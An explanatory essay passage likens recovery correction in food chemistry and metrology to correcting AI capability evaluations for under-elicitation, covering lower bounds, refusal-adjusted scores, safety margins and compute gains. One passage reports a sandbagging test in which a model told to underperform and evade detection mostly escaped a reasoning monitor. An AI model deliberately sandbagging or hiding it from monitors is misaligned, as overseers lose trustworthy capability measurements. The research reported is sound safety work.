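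The same applies to protein. The article *In a measurement, a most basic concept is "measurand"* argues that choosing a measurement process does not change the measurand someone has already chosen. A food company that wants to measure protein is still trying to do so when it uses the Kjeldahl method, even though the method measures nitrogen. This seems right, and it counts against treating "protein by Kjeldahl" as a quantity whose measured value cannot be wrong.

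In 2008, many thousands of infants in China fell ill from milk containing melamine, an industrial chemical that is two-thirds nitrogen. Suppliers had added it to watered-down milk so that the milk would pass protein tests. With the usual conversion factor for milk, each gram of melamine counts as more than 4 g of protein. Under the empirical definition, the method had no bias and the milk had a high "protein by Kjeldahl" content.

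CCQM suggests a more modest solution, defining the measurand as the amount of nitrogen in the food. Other methods can check that amount, and anyone who wants to know about protein can then choose a conversion factor and take responsibility for it.

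## When law or custom fixes the uncorrected number

A chemist may know a method's recovery well, be able to correct for it cheaply, and still be right to compare the raw result with a legal limit. This happens when regulators used raw results to set the limit. Thompson and colleagues allow for it in the first of their recommendations, which asks chemists to correct quantitative results for recovery "unless there are specific reasons for not doing so". The reasons they give are:

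- the method is empirical
- a law or contract sets a limit that rests on uncorrected data
- the recovery is close to 100 percent

An invented example shows why the origin of a limit matters. A regulator who wants to limit a contaminant in dried fruit tests fruit from careful growers, using a method that recovers 70 percent of the contaminant. Almost all the raw results are below 80 micrograms per kilogram, so the regulator sets the limit at 80. Later, an inspector uses the same method to test a batch that contains 100 micrograms per kilogram and gets a raw result of 70.

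Dividing by 0.70 turns the raw result into 100 and the limit into 114. The inspector could therefore make four comparisons (ignoring uncertainty for now):

| Result | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Raw, 70 | Raw, 80 | Passes |
| Corrected, 100 | Corrected, 114 | Passes |
| Corrected, 100 | Raw, 80 | Fails |
| Raw, 70 | Corrected, 114 | Passes |

The first two comparisons always agree, because dividing both numbers by 0.70 doesn't change which is larger. In the third, the batch fails although it contains no more of the contaminant than the regulator meant to allow. The last comparison gives the right verdict here, but it would wrongly pass a batch containing 160, whose raw result would be 112.

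If toxicologists had instead chosen 80 as the largest amount that people can safely eat, the limit would apply to the true content, and the inspector would have to correct the raw result. Without the correction, a batch with a raw result of 70 would pass even though it contains too much. Because the number 80 is the same in both cases, the inspector has to find out how the regulator arrived at it.

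Thompson et al. wanted chemists normally to correct their results, but expected laboratories to go on reporting raw data "for the foreseeable future" where limits are based on such data. They asked chemists always to state whether they had corrected a result and, if so, by how much and how they worked out the correction. They also wanted every laboratory to determine its recovery when it validates a method, even if it never corrects, so that people can convert between raw and corrected results. A laboratory can then give the raw figure to the inspector and the corrected one to anyone who wants to know the actual amount in the fruit.

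### How Codex dropped the general rule

IUPAC, ISO and AOAC International, an association that publishes standard methods of chemical analysis, sponsored these guidelines. According to a footnote, AOAC "embraces the scientific principles" but does not agree with the main recommendation, that chemists should correct for recovery as a general policy.

The guidelines then went to the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations body that sets international food standards, and its committee on methods of analysis discussed them in 2001. Codex's *Consideration of Harmonized Guidelines for the Use of Recovery Information* records that the United Kingdom's delegation introduced the subject. Laboratories often corrected for recovery when they measured aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds, but practice varied for pesticides and veterinary drugs. National laws also differed, and the delegation thought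 this might cause problems in trade. For example, an exporting country could pass a shipment on its raw result, and the importing country could reject it on the corrected one.

Some delegations argued that using a recovery for every kind of food would be a substantial burden on laboratories, especially those testing for many pesticides at once. A laboratory that looks for 300 pesticides in 40 foods (invented figures) has 12,000 combinations, and each could have a different recovery. These delegations wanted to let chemists decide whether to correct, as long as they reported what they had done.

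The objection is partly about the reliability of corrections, as well as the cost of measuring recovery. The committee accepted the recommendation that laboratories determine recovery whenever they validate a method, which they can do with a few representative foods. The extra expense comes from finding out whether a recovery measured in lettuce also holds for spinach. If it doesn't, a correction based on lettuce would be unreliable for spinach. Many delegations raised this problem directly, noting that processing and extraction affect recovery.

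Other delegations argued that Codex did not need the "best estimate of the result", which is what the GUM aims for, but only comparable results, and in trade a buyer and a seller do mainly need to agree. The need for comparable results is itself a reason to correct, though, unless the laboratories all use the same method or report their recoveries. If one laboratory recovers 70 percent of a substance and another recovers 95 percent, they will get 70 and 95 units from dried fruit that contains 100, while correcting would give both of them 100.

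The text the committee endorsed only partly provides for the sharing of recovery information that the delegations proposed. The committee thought the first two sentences of Recommendation 1 would create difficulties by making correction a general requirement, so it endorsed the guidelines without them. In Codex's *Harmonized IUPAC Guidelines for the Use of Recovery Information on Analytical Measurement*, the recommendation starts with the duty to state whether a result is corrected. A laboratory must also state the size of any correction it makes, but it doesn't have to state its recovery if it makes none. Someone who receives a raw result of 70 learns that it is uncorrected, but not whether the true content is closer to 74 or to 100.

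The committee's cut also removed the list of exceptions, including the one for limits based on uncorrected data. Codex therefore lets chemists choose whether to correct their results, without telling them to check whether a limit was based on uncorrected data.

### The European Union's rules

The European Union's rules on correcting for recovery differ between contaminants. The strictest are in *Commission Regulation (EC) No 333/2007* (2007), which covers metals and several other contaminants, including some that form when food is processed. If a method includes an extraction step, the laboratory must correct the result for recovery and report the recovery. If the method has no extraction step, as is common for metals, the laboratory may leave the result uncorrected, but must say so and provide evidence that the method is unbiased, ideally by analysing a certified reference material.

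For polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, which can form when food is smoked or charred, the European Commission accepts methods that recover anywhere from 50 to 120 percent of the amount present. If a smoked fish contained 10 micrograms per kilogram, two laboratories with acceptable methods could get raw results of 5 and 12. Without correction, whether the fish was judged legal could depend on which laboratory tested it.

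The rules for mycotoxins, the group of mould poisons that includes aflatoxins, are looser. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/2782*, laboratories correct results for recovery "where appropriate and relevant", and don't need to if the recovery is between 90 and 110 percent. This range gives numerical limits to Thompson and colleagues' exception for recoveries close to 100 percent.

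Some limits apply to the sum of several toxins, and laboratories that correct for recovery generally have to correct each toxin before adding. Suppose a food contains 18 units of one toxin and 2 of another, and a laboratory recovers 70 percent of the first and all of the second. The uncorrected total is 14.6. Dividing it by the average recovery of 85 percent gives 17.2, while correcting each toxin separately gives the true total of 20.

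Laboratories have the most freedom with pesticides. The European Commission's *Analytical Quality Control and Method Validation Procedures for Pesticide Residues Analysis*, in the edition that laboratories had to implement by January 2024, lets them leave results uncorrected if the average bias is below 20 percent and their expanded uncertainty is no more than 50 percent. If the bias is larger, they can correct for it with an average recovery from validation or later quality checks, or with the recovery from spiked samples analysed alongside the real ones. The notice *EU* from INC, a trade body for nuts and dried fruit, mentions a newer edition from late 2025.

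Suppose a food contains 100 units of a contaminant and the laboratory's method extracts 85 percent of it:

| Contaminant | What the laboratory does at 85 percent recovery | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Processing contaminant, with an extraction step | Must correct | 100 |
| Mycotoxin | Corrects where appropriate and relevant | Usually 100 |
| Pesticide | May leave the result uncorrected | 85 |

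The British delegation described similar differences to Codex in 2001, when laboratories already corrected more often for aflatoxins than for pesticides.

### How a wide uncertainty hides the bias

The EU can tolerate uncorrected bias in pesticide results partly because it allows for so much uncertainty when it enforces the limits. The default expanded uncertainty is 50 percent of the result, a figure that comes from tests in which many European laboratories analysed the same samples. A food breaks the limit only if the result is still above it after the laboratory subtracts the uncertainty:

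x − 0.5x > limit, so x > 2 × limit

A laboratory therefore has to measure more than twice the legal limit before authorities normally treat the food as non-compliant.

Suppose the limit is 1 mg/kg and some lettuce contains 2.2 mg/kg. A laboratory with a recovery of 85 percent measures 1.87 mg/kg, subtracts half of that and gets 0.94, so the lettuce passes. A laboratory with a recovery of 115 percent measures 2.53 mg/kg and gets 1.27 after subtracting half, so the lettuce fails. Under the guidance, neither laboratory has to correct its result for recovery, so the difference in their biases decides the outcome.

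The wide uncertainty protects growers from false accusations. Even at a recovery of 115 percent, lettuce fails only if it contains more than 2/1.15, or about 1.7 mg/kg, which is well over the limit. Consumers get no similar protection, because at 85 percent recovery lettuce can contain up to 2.35 mg/kg and still pass. This leniency suits a rule that requires proof "beyond reasonable doubt" before rejecting a lot, but a low bias adds to it.

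From January 2027, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/765* (2026) will make the 50 percent figure binding for every pesticide except copper, which gets 20 percent. If a residue is so high that someone could exceed the acute reference dose (the amount a person can take in over a short time without appreciable risk), authorities may subtract a smaller uncertainty and so reject food at a lower reading. The regulation provides for correcting the result only "if necessary".

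The European Commission requires laboratories to prepare each food the way regulators did when they set its pesticide limit, even if this means including parts that people don't normally eat. For example, laboratories analyse stone fruit without the stones, but calculate the residue as if the stones were included and contained no pesticide.

Suppose a 200 g peach has a 20 g stone, and its flesh contains 0.11 mg/kg of a pesticide. Counting the stone's weight, the peach contains 0.11 × 180/200 = 0.099 mg/kg. If the limit for whole peaches is 0.1 mg/kg, this peach is within it, even though the figure for the flesh is higher than 0.1. People eat only the flesh, so 0.11 is the better guide to their exposure, but only 0.099 is comparable with the limit. An inspector uses the same reasoning when comparing a raw result with a limit based on raw results.

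### Instruments within a legal tolerance

People also use uncorrected readings in legal metrology, which covers measurements that the law regulates, such as those made by shop scales and fuel pumps. An official verifies the instrument by comparing it with a standard. If its error is no larger than the maximum permissible error, the owner can use its readings without correcting them.

Font Avila (2026) defends this practice in *Using corrections to compensate systematic errors in measuring instruments*, the OIML Bulletin article that opposes a single mandatory approach. The article argues, against some people's objections, that a measurement without corrections can still be traceable, meaning that an unbroken chain of calibrations links it to a reference. According to the article, the definition of traceability doesn't require a correction at every link, and the accreditation standard for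 laboratories allows several ways of taking bias into account. Requiring corrections can also be expensive, because a laboratory would need a calibration at every value it uses.

Clause F.2.4.2 of the GUM covers verified instruments. If nobody knows an instrument's own error, the user has to treat every error within the permitted limits as equally likely. For a tolerance of ± E, this makes the average error zero and the standard uncertainty E/√3. A shop scale with a tolerance of ± 5 g, for example, needs no correction and has a standard uncertainty of 2.9 g from this source. This doesn't conflict with the GUM's rule to correct for known effects, because the shopkeeper doesn't know whether the scale reads high or low.

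Font Avila thinks someone who knows the correction from a calibration certificate can still ignore it if it makes little difference to the uncertainty, and gives the example of a laboratory checking a dial thermometer at 100 °C. The dial has a mark every 5 °C and a maximum permissible error of ± 5 °C. The laboratory compares it with a much more accurate thermometer, which has a known correction of 0.021 °C and a maximum error of 0.10 °C. Reading the dial by eye contributes a standard uncertainty of 0.29 °C, far more than any other source.

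If the laboratory applies the correction, the expanded uncertainty is about 0.58 °C. If it ignores the correction and allows for any error up to 0.10 °C, the expanded uncertainty is

2 × √(0.29² + (0.10/√3)²) = 0.59 °C

The extra 0.01 °C is irrelevant to a thermometer that may be wrong by 5 °C.

The correction matters more when the standard's error is large compared with the tolerance. In another of Font Avila's examples, an inspector checks a balance at 200 g, where the maximum permissible error is ± 2 mg. If the inspector's weight belongs to a class with errors of at most 0.3 mg, the inspector can treat it as exactly 200 g. The next class down allows errors of up to 1 mg, half the balance's tolerance, so the inspector has to use the mass on the weight's certificate.

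Suppose the balance reads 2.5 mg too high and should fail, and the cheaper weight is 1 mg too light. If the inspector treats the weight as exactly 200 g, the balance seems to read only 1.5 mg too high, and it passes. Legal metrology normally prevents this by limiting the standard's permissible error to between a third and a fifth of the instrument's.

The tolerance limits the error of each instrument. A shopkeeper's scale and a customer's scale will roughly agree even if they are wrong in opposite directions, as long as both errors are small. A food limit based on raw results sets no maximum for the error of the test method. A method that loses 30 percent of a contaminant can still correctly show whether a food meets the limit, but only if the method used to set the limit also lost 30 percent.

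### When the method improves

Suppose the dried-fruit inspector switches to a better method, which recovers 95 percent of the contaminant instead of 70. The batch still contains 100 micrograms per kilogram, but the raw result rises from 70 to 95. The limit is still 80, so the batch now fails.

If R is the inspector's recovery, a batch passes when its true content is no more than 80/R. The regulator meant to allow up to 80/0.70, or 114. The inspector's test enforces that only when R is also 0.70:

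| Inspector's recovery | Raw result for the batch | Verdict | Highest true content that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | Passes | 160 |
| 70% | 70 | Passes | 114 |
| 95% | 95 | Fails | 84 |

When a legal limit applies to the uncorrected result, food can contain more of a contaminant and still pass if the laboratory's method loses more of it during analysis. A grower who can choose between laboratories then has a reason to pick the one whose method loses the most, and a laboratory that improves its method may lose customers.

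If the inspector knows both recoveries, they can convert the new result to the old method's scale, 95 × 0.70/0.95 = 70, and compare it with the limit of 80. Or the regulator can restate the limit as a true content of 80/0.70 = 114 and require everyone to correct their results. Either way, someone has to know the recovery behind the original limit. Similarly, AI evaluators who compare unadjusted scores with a capability threshold would need to know what elicitation was assumed when the threshold was set.

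There may often be no single recovery. If the regulator's survey had combined results from laboratories with recoveries between 60 and 90 percent, a raw limit of 80 could correspond to a true content between 89 and 133. The regulator would then have to repeat the survey or choose a new limit on other grounds, such as safety.

The regulator could also require everyone to keep using the old method. This would make the old method an empirical method and keep results comparable with the limit, but laboratories could no longer benefit from a better one.

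Leaving the result uncorrected is therefore justified only while the result and the limit have the same bias. If the regulator tells laboratories to correct their results but leaves the limit at 80, the batch fails again, this time with a corrected result of 100. The instruction to correct and the new limit of 114 have to take effect on the same day.

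## What AI evaluators do about suspected under-elicitation

A food inspector who knows how much of a contaminant a method loses can convert the result before comparing it with a limit. AI evaluators rarely know how much of a model's ability a test has missed, but they still have to decide what to do about it. Suppose a model scores 50, its developer requires extra safeguards at 55, and the evaluators suspect that the test drew out too little. (The numbers are invented.) They can respond in four ways, each of which has a counterpart in metrology:

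| Response | Metrological counterpart | What happens to the score of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit harder | Removing the cause of the bias | They improve the test, run it again and get 58 |
| Call the score a lower bound | A qualified report | They report "at least 50" |
| Adjust the score | A correction | They add 8 and report 58 |
| Act at a lower level | A safety limit | They report 50, but the developer adds safeguards from 45 upwards |

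Developers often combine several of these.

### Eliciting harder

Eurachem advises chemists to remove the cause of a bias if they can, and most guidance for AI evaluators also starts with this advice. The best argument for it is that evaluators don't have to guess how much the bias lowered the score. If a model scores 58 after they give it better tools, they know it can score 58.

According to the Future of Life Institute, the EU's code of practice requires developers who sign it to use elicitation that matches both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developers expect it to be used. The methods it lists include more computing time per answer, better tools, further training and better prompts. Signatories also have to minimise deception by the model during the test.

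Anthropic once had a rule to use 1 percent of compute for elicitation. In October 2024 it replaced this with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely adversaries, because specific methods can go out of date. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July contains neither rule. In it, Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, but doesn't define how much elicitation is enough.

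A general promise does not prevent simple omissions. In a 2024 review posted on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and began tracking such omissions.

Evaluators can also overestimate a model's capability. If they try fifty prompts on the same tasks and report the best score, some of the improvement will be luck. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

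The guide builds on AISI's protocol and draft guidance from NIST, and recommends splitting the tasks into three sets. With 100 tasks, evaluators might use 3 to explore how the model behaves, 72 to tune the prompts and settings, and 25 for the score they report. The split protects the reported score from an upward bias but makes it less precise. If the model's success rate is 60 percent, a score from 25 tasks has a standard uncertainty of about 10 points, compared with 5 points from all 100.

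The network's guide leaves out the interpretation of results, so it gives no advice on adjusting scores or adding margins. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft open for comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices in this field as only beginning to emerge.

It's hard to know when to stop eliciting, because someone may always find a better prompt or tool later. Evaluators can also run out of time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, includes AISI's tests of how well people can monitor Astra. AISI had limited time and could not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent.

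Better prompts may also fail if a model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do this on 400 questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of them for an earlier model. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged on its own, though this test isn't evidence that Astra does, since it was following instructions.

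### Calling the score a lower bound

OpenAI tried various prompts and tools on Astra, but still describes its evaluations as "a lower bound on potential capabilities". More prompting, further training or longer runs could reveal greater capabilities. Reporting a lower bound takes the least effort of the possible responses, and the best argument for it is that nobody has to invent a number. It resembles the chemist's certificate that covers only the "available" pesticide. It is less informative than the factory's report in Phillips and colleagues, which gives the size of the bias as well as its direction.

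A lower bound can show that a model has reached a threshold, but not that it is below one. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made this objection to similar wording in OpenAI's 2025 safety policy, arguing that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities".

OpenAI's decision on Astra and biological weapons shows the difficulty of relying on a score that may understate a model's capability. Its policy has two thresholds, High and the more serious Critical. In one test for Critical, Astra had to predict how well variants of a gene-delivery virus would package. It scored 0.528, below OpenAI's threshold of 0.600. Astra also fell short in the three other current tests, and OpenAI concluded that it didn't need Critical safeguards. But if 0.528 is only a lower bound, it can't by itself show that the model's capability is below 0.600. The conclusion also depends on a judgement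 that the gap between the score and the model's true capability is small, or that the threshold is cautious enough to allow for it.

OpenAI does have some grounds for that judgement. It tests a "helpful-only" version of Astra, without the usual refusals, for abilities that Astra is trained to refuse to use. It also calls the thresholds indicative and set them partly from expert opinion, so a score just under 0.600 doesn't necessarily mean the model is nearly dangerous.

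Not every score is a lower bound. Astra got 100 percent on a test of exploiting known flaws in a browser's software, but OpenAI thinks that result may be inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI built another version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, which removes one cause of the upward bias.

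Developers sometimes express their doubt more strongly by saying they can't rule out a capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, used this wording about Astra and cyberattacks. By September 3, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. "Cannot rule out" is more useful than "at least 50" because it puts the burden on the developer to show that a model is below the threshold.

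Anthropic acted on similar doubts in February 2026. It had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but found this increasingly hard to establish without subjective judgements. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

Uncertainty can also raise a risk rating. In September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour in its new models as "low rather than very low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain. The rating concerns the models' behaviour, not their capability, but a reader who sees only "low" can't tell how much of the rating reflects evidence of danger and how much reflects uncertainty.

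### Adjusting the score

OpenAI does adjust some scores, for one cause of under-elicitation. Astra refuses some questions about biology, so its score can be lower than its knowledge would allow. OpenAI identifies these refusals and gives a second score that counts them as successes. It did this in four tests for the High threshold:

| Test | Score | Refusals counted as successes | Indicative threshold |
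|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge of each stage of making a biological threat | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

OpenAI reports that Astra is above the threshold in three of the four tests. Without the adjustment, it would be above the threshold in only two. As a precaution, OpenAI therefore treats the model as High, although it thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to be useful.

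The case for adjusting is strongest for refusals, because evaluators know the cause and can count how often it occurs. But counting every refusal as a success gives what OpenAI calls a "conservative upper bound", whereas a correction in the GUM's sense should give a best estimate.

The hands-on knowledge test has 60 multiple-choice questions, so 63.33 percent corresponds to 38 correct answers and 90 percent to 54. The adjustment adds 16 questions that Astra refused or didn't fully answer. How many of them could it have got right? SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, handles refusals differently in its own tests, by leaving refused questions out of the calculation. Applied here, that would give 38 out of 44, or 86 percent. JCGM's approach to the titration, with every number from 0 to 16 equally likely, would add 8 correct answers:

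| Assumption about the 16 questions | Adjusted score |
|---|---|
| None right | 63% |
| A quarter right, as if guessing among four choices | 70% |
| Half right, the average of an even spread | 77% |
| The same share right as among the other 44 | 86% |
| All right | 90% |

The threshold is 80 percent, and Astra would need to get 10 of the 16 refused questions right to reach it. Whether it does depends on the choice of distribution, which hardly mattered in the titration. An even spread is hard to defend when the model got 86 percent of the other questions right, but the refused questions could be harder than the rest.

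OpenAI could replace the assumption with a measurement by giving the same 60 questions to a helpful-only version of the model, but this is an imperfect substitute because removing refusals doesn't always raise a score. In a Critical test on how mutations affect a protein, the ordinary model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only one 0.35. OpenAI uses the higher of the two scores, which is cautious but biases the result slightly upward, since the higher score may be partly due to luck.

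For the test on published protocols, the upper bound is more informative than any best estimate. Even if Astra had answered every refused question correctly, it would have scored 45.37 percent, well below the threshold of 54. Refusals therefore can't explain why it missed the threshold, although weak prompts or tools still could. OpenAI publishes both scores for each test, so readers who disagree with its assumption can use the other score.

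### Acting at a lower level

A developer can leave the score unchanged and act before it reaches the level of concern. This keeps the published score comparable with other scores and lets the developer be cautious without claiming to know exactly how far the score understates the model's capability.

Google DeepMind described such a system in its February 2025 safety framework. It planned "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold" to show when a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. It would give models suitable tools during the tests, and could change the threshold if progress was too fast for the existing safety buffer. Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still relies on identifying dangerous capability levels. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls it an improvement overall, but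 criticises its dependence on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also calls for signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for under-elicitation, among other uncertainties, but the code doesn't specify its size. An example framework that METR (2025) based on the code similarly combines state-of-the-art elicitation with "appropriate safety margins".

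Anthropic's original policy included a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure of how much computing power and better methods have gone into a model. Anthropic dropped the requirement in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer should be. It also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it had relied on rough predictions instead.

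The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* instead required a model to be "sufficiently far away" from a threshold. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". Stating margins in words avoids false precision, but an outsider can't check whether one model's margin is smaller than another's.

Many of these margins were also meant to cover things other than under-elicitation, such as progress made after a test. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, with a buffer to cover the time between tests. METR studied what "safety margin" to add for later improvements to an AI agent.

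A developer can't use the same points twice. Suppose the threshold is 55, the alert level is 45, and a model is likely to improve by 6 points before the next test. That leaves 4 points for under-elicitation. A model that scores 44 doesn't set off the alert, but if the elicitation gap is 8 points it can already do 52, and will reach 58 before anyone tests it again. (These numbers are invented.)

### Is there a safe direction?

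JCGM prefers a best estimate to a deliberately cautious one partly because it's usually impossible to say which direction is safe. A decision about AI safeguards may be an exception, because erring in one direction can be much worse than erring in the other.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer that underestimates a model and releases it without safeguards may not be able to undo the damage. For example, nobody can reliably recover stolen model weights. If the developer overestimates the model instead, it can usually remove the safeguards later. OpenAI says laboratory studies might eventually change its decision to treat Astra as High.

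Overestimating a model's capabilities still does harm. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released for general use in June 2026, block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Only a small number of trusted partners could use the model without them. If a model isn't actually dangerous, such restrictions deny useful help to vaccine researchers and people defending computer networks without protecting anyone. OpenAI had to pause some internal work on Astra until it met the new security rules, and the monitoring it added has a "significant compute cost". OpenAI had good reason to take these steps, but a false alarm could cause the same disruption.

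Anthropic argues in its current policy that delays could even increase risk, because if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This argument deserves some suspicion because Anthropic benefits from continuing. It is also much stronger against stopping development than against releasing a model with added safeguards.

Warnings about dangerous capabilities lose credibility if evaluators issue them too often. On the hands-on knowledge test, earlier models had also passed the threshold once OpenAI counted refusals as successes. A test that every new model passes can't help a developer tell them apart, and OpenAI is considering retiring this one. METR (2024) explicitly tried to avoid being "overly conservative" when it designed its example protocol for testing dangerous capabilities.

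For decisions about safeguards against catastrophic misuse, it is therefore usually safer to overestimate a model's capability, as long as the safeguards are affordable and reversible. But if a hospital is deciding whether to rely on the model to find flaws in its software, overestimating it is more dangerous than underestimating it. A developer that raised the published score as a precaution against misuse would mislead the hospital.

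### What a margin adds to a correction

In a single pass-or-fail decision, adding 10 points to a score has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 10. Similarly, the factory described by Phillips and colleagues could change its acceptance limits instead of correcting each reading. But the size of a correction depends on how large the elicitation gap probably is, while the size of a margin also depends on how bad each mistake would be.

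Suppose evaluators estimate that the gap is 8 points, with a standard uncertainty of 4, and the threshold is 55. (These numbers are invented too.) For a model that scores 45, the best estimate is 53. Let p be the probability that the model's real ability is at or above the threshold, L the cost of missing a dangerous model and F the cost of a false alarm. Adding safeguards has the lower expected cost when

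p × L > (1 − p) × F, or p > F/(F + L)

If the two mistakes are equally costly, the developer should act when p is above 50 percent. That happens when the score plus 8 reaches 55, so the developer acts at 47. If missing a dangerous model is nine times as costly, it should act when p is above 10 percent. For a bell curve, this lowers the level by another 1.28 × 4, or about 5 points:

| Relative cost of missing a dangerous model | Allowance for the expected gap | Allowance for caution | Score at which to act |
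|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to a false alarm | 8 | 0 | 47 |
| Nine times a false alarm | 8 | 5 | 42 |
| One-ninth of a false alarm | 8 | −5 | 52 |

The 8 points come from evidence about the test, and the other 5 from a judgement about consequences. Better experiments might show that the gap is only 3 points, which would raise the level at which the developer should act, or they might reduce the uncertainty in the gap, which would shrink the allowance for caution. A regulator who cares more about catastrophic harm than the developer does could keep the same estimate of the gap but choose a larger allowance.

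If the developer announces only that it will act at 42, nobody else can make these changes. As with the voltmeter, it is better to state the estimate and the margin separately. But a developer that has no estimate of the gap can only choose the whole 13 points by judgement.

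## Can the elicitation gap be estimated well enough to correct for it?

The most direct way to estimate an elicitation gap is to test the same model twice, first with the ordinary setup and then with better tools, a larger computing budget or further training. The difference between the scores is the part of the gap that the better setup closed.

The five- to twentyfold figure that AISI cites comes from Epoch AI's 2023 paper *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which put the cost of such gains at less than 1 percent of the cost of the extra training. The figure is a multiple of training compute, so evaluators can't add it to a score of 42. To correct a score, they need to know the gap in points on their own test.

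METR (2024) measured the gap in percentage points, using 195 fairly easy tasks and several versions of GPT-4. The model completed 5 percent of the tasks before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and 30 percent afterwards. METR then improved the prompts, added tools and trained a second model to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step, which raised the score to 38 percent. The 30 and 38 percent scores each had an uncertainty of about 6 points, so the 8-point increase was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model much once its developer has trained it well for this kind of work.

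METR also explained why its estimate could be wrong in either direction. It had chosen tasks that were likely to show differences between setups, which would exaggerate the gap. But it had no direct access to the model's weights and left many obvious methods untried, which would understate it. Two ready-made open-source tools did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one, so a more elaborate setup can lower a score.

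### How far the gap varies

Much better data now exist for one kind of elicitation, letting the model work for longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They compared scores at the budgets that published tests typically use with scores at larger ones. They measured budgets in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes:

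| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
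| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |

The figures after the ± appear to be standard deviations across models.

An evaluator who added the gap from Humanity's Last Exam to a HealthBench score would make that score about 12 points too high. Even within one benchmark, the gap varies so much between models that the average predicts the next model's gap poorly. As with the ten livers, testing more models would give a more precise average but still leave the next model's gap with a standard uncertainty of about 10 points.

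By the break-even rule, the correction for Humanity's Last Exam is still worth making. If the next model resembles these six, leaving its score uncorrected gives a typical error of √(11.9² + 10.4²), or 15.8 points. Adding 11.9 points reduces the error to about 11, allowing for the uncertainty in an average of only six models.

That is an improvement on average, and it can be a bad deal for a particular model. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports what happened when three models could spend more than $0.80 per task on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The comparison is a careful one because it uses the same run twice, once in full and once as if it had stopped at $0.80, so luck between runs plays no part. Suppose an evaluator had known the gains of two of the models and used their average to correct the third:

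| Model | Actual gain | Average gain of the other two | Error without correction | Error with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8 | 6.5 | 18.8 too low | 12.3 too low |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 10.3 | 10.7 | 10.3 too low | 0.4 too high |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 14.6 | 2.6 too low | 12.0 too high |

The correction is nearly perfect for DeepSeek, helps somewhat with Claude and makes the GPT-5.5 score much less accurate. The typical error over all three falls only from 12.5 to 9.9 points. GPT-5.5 gained little from extra spending because it had finished most of the challenges it could solve before spending $0.80. On a network defense test, extra spending did not meaningfully improve results, often because the model kept making queries after missing the key clue.

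The gap also depends on the token budget the evaluator starts from. TerminalBench gains only 1.3 points in the first table because McFadyen and colleagues measured from 7.3 million tokens, the top of a range of published budgets that begins below 1 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same line of research, reports a gain of about 25 percent on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. A correction measured from one starting budget is therefore wrong for a test that used another.

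The gap also depends on what counts as better elicitation. HealthBench scores barely change with more tokens. But when McFadyen et al. let models submit repeated answers and counted the best one, the share of answers that passed rose by 14.2 points. Some of that gain wouldn't help a patient, because models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a larger budget added 15.5 points when models got feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when they didn't.

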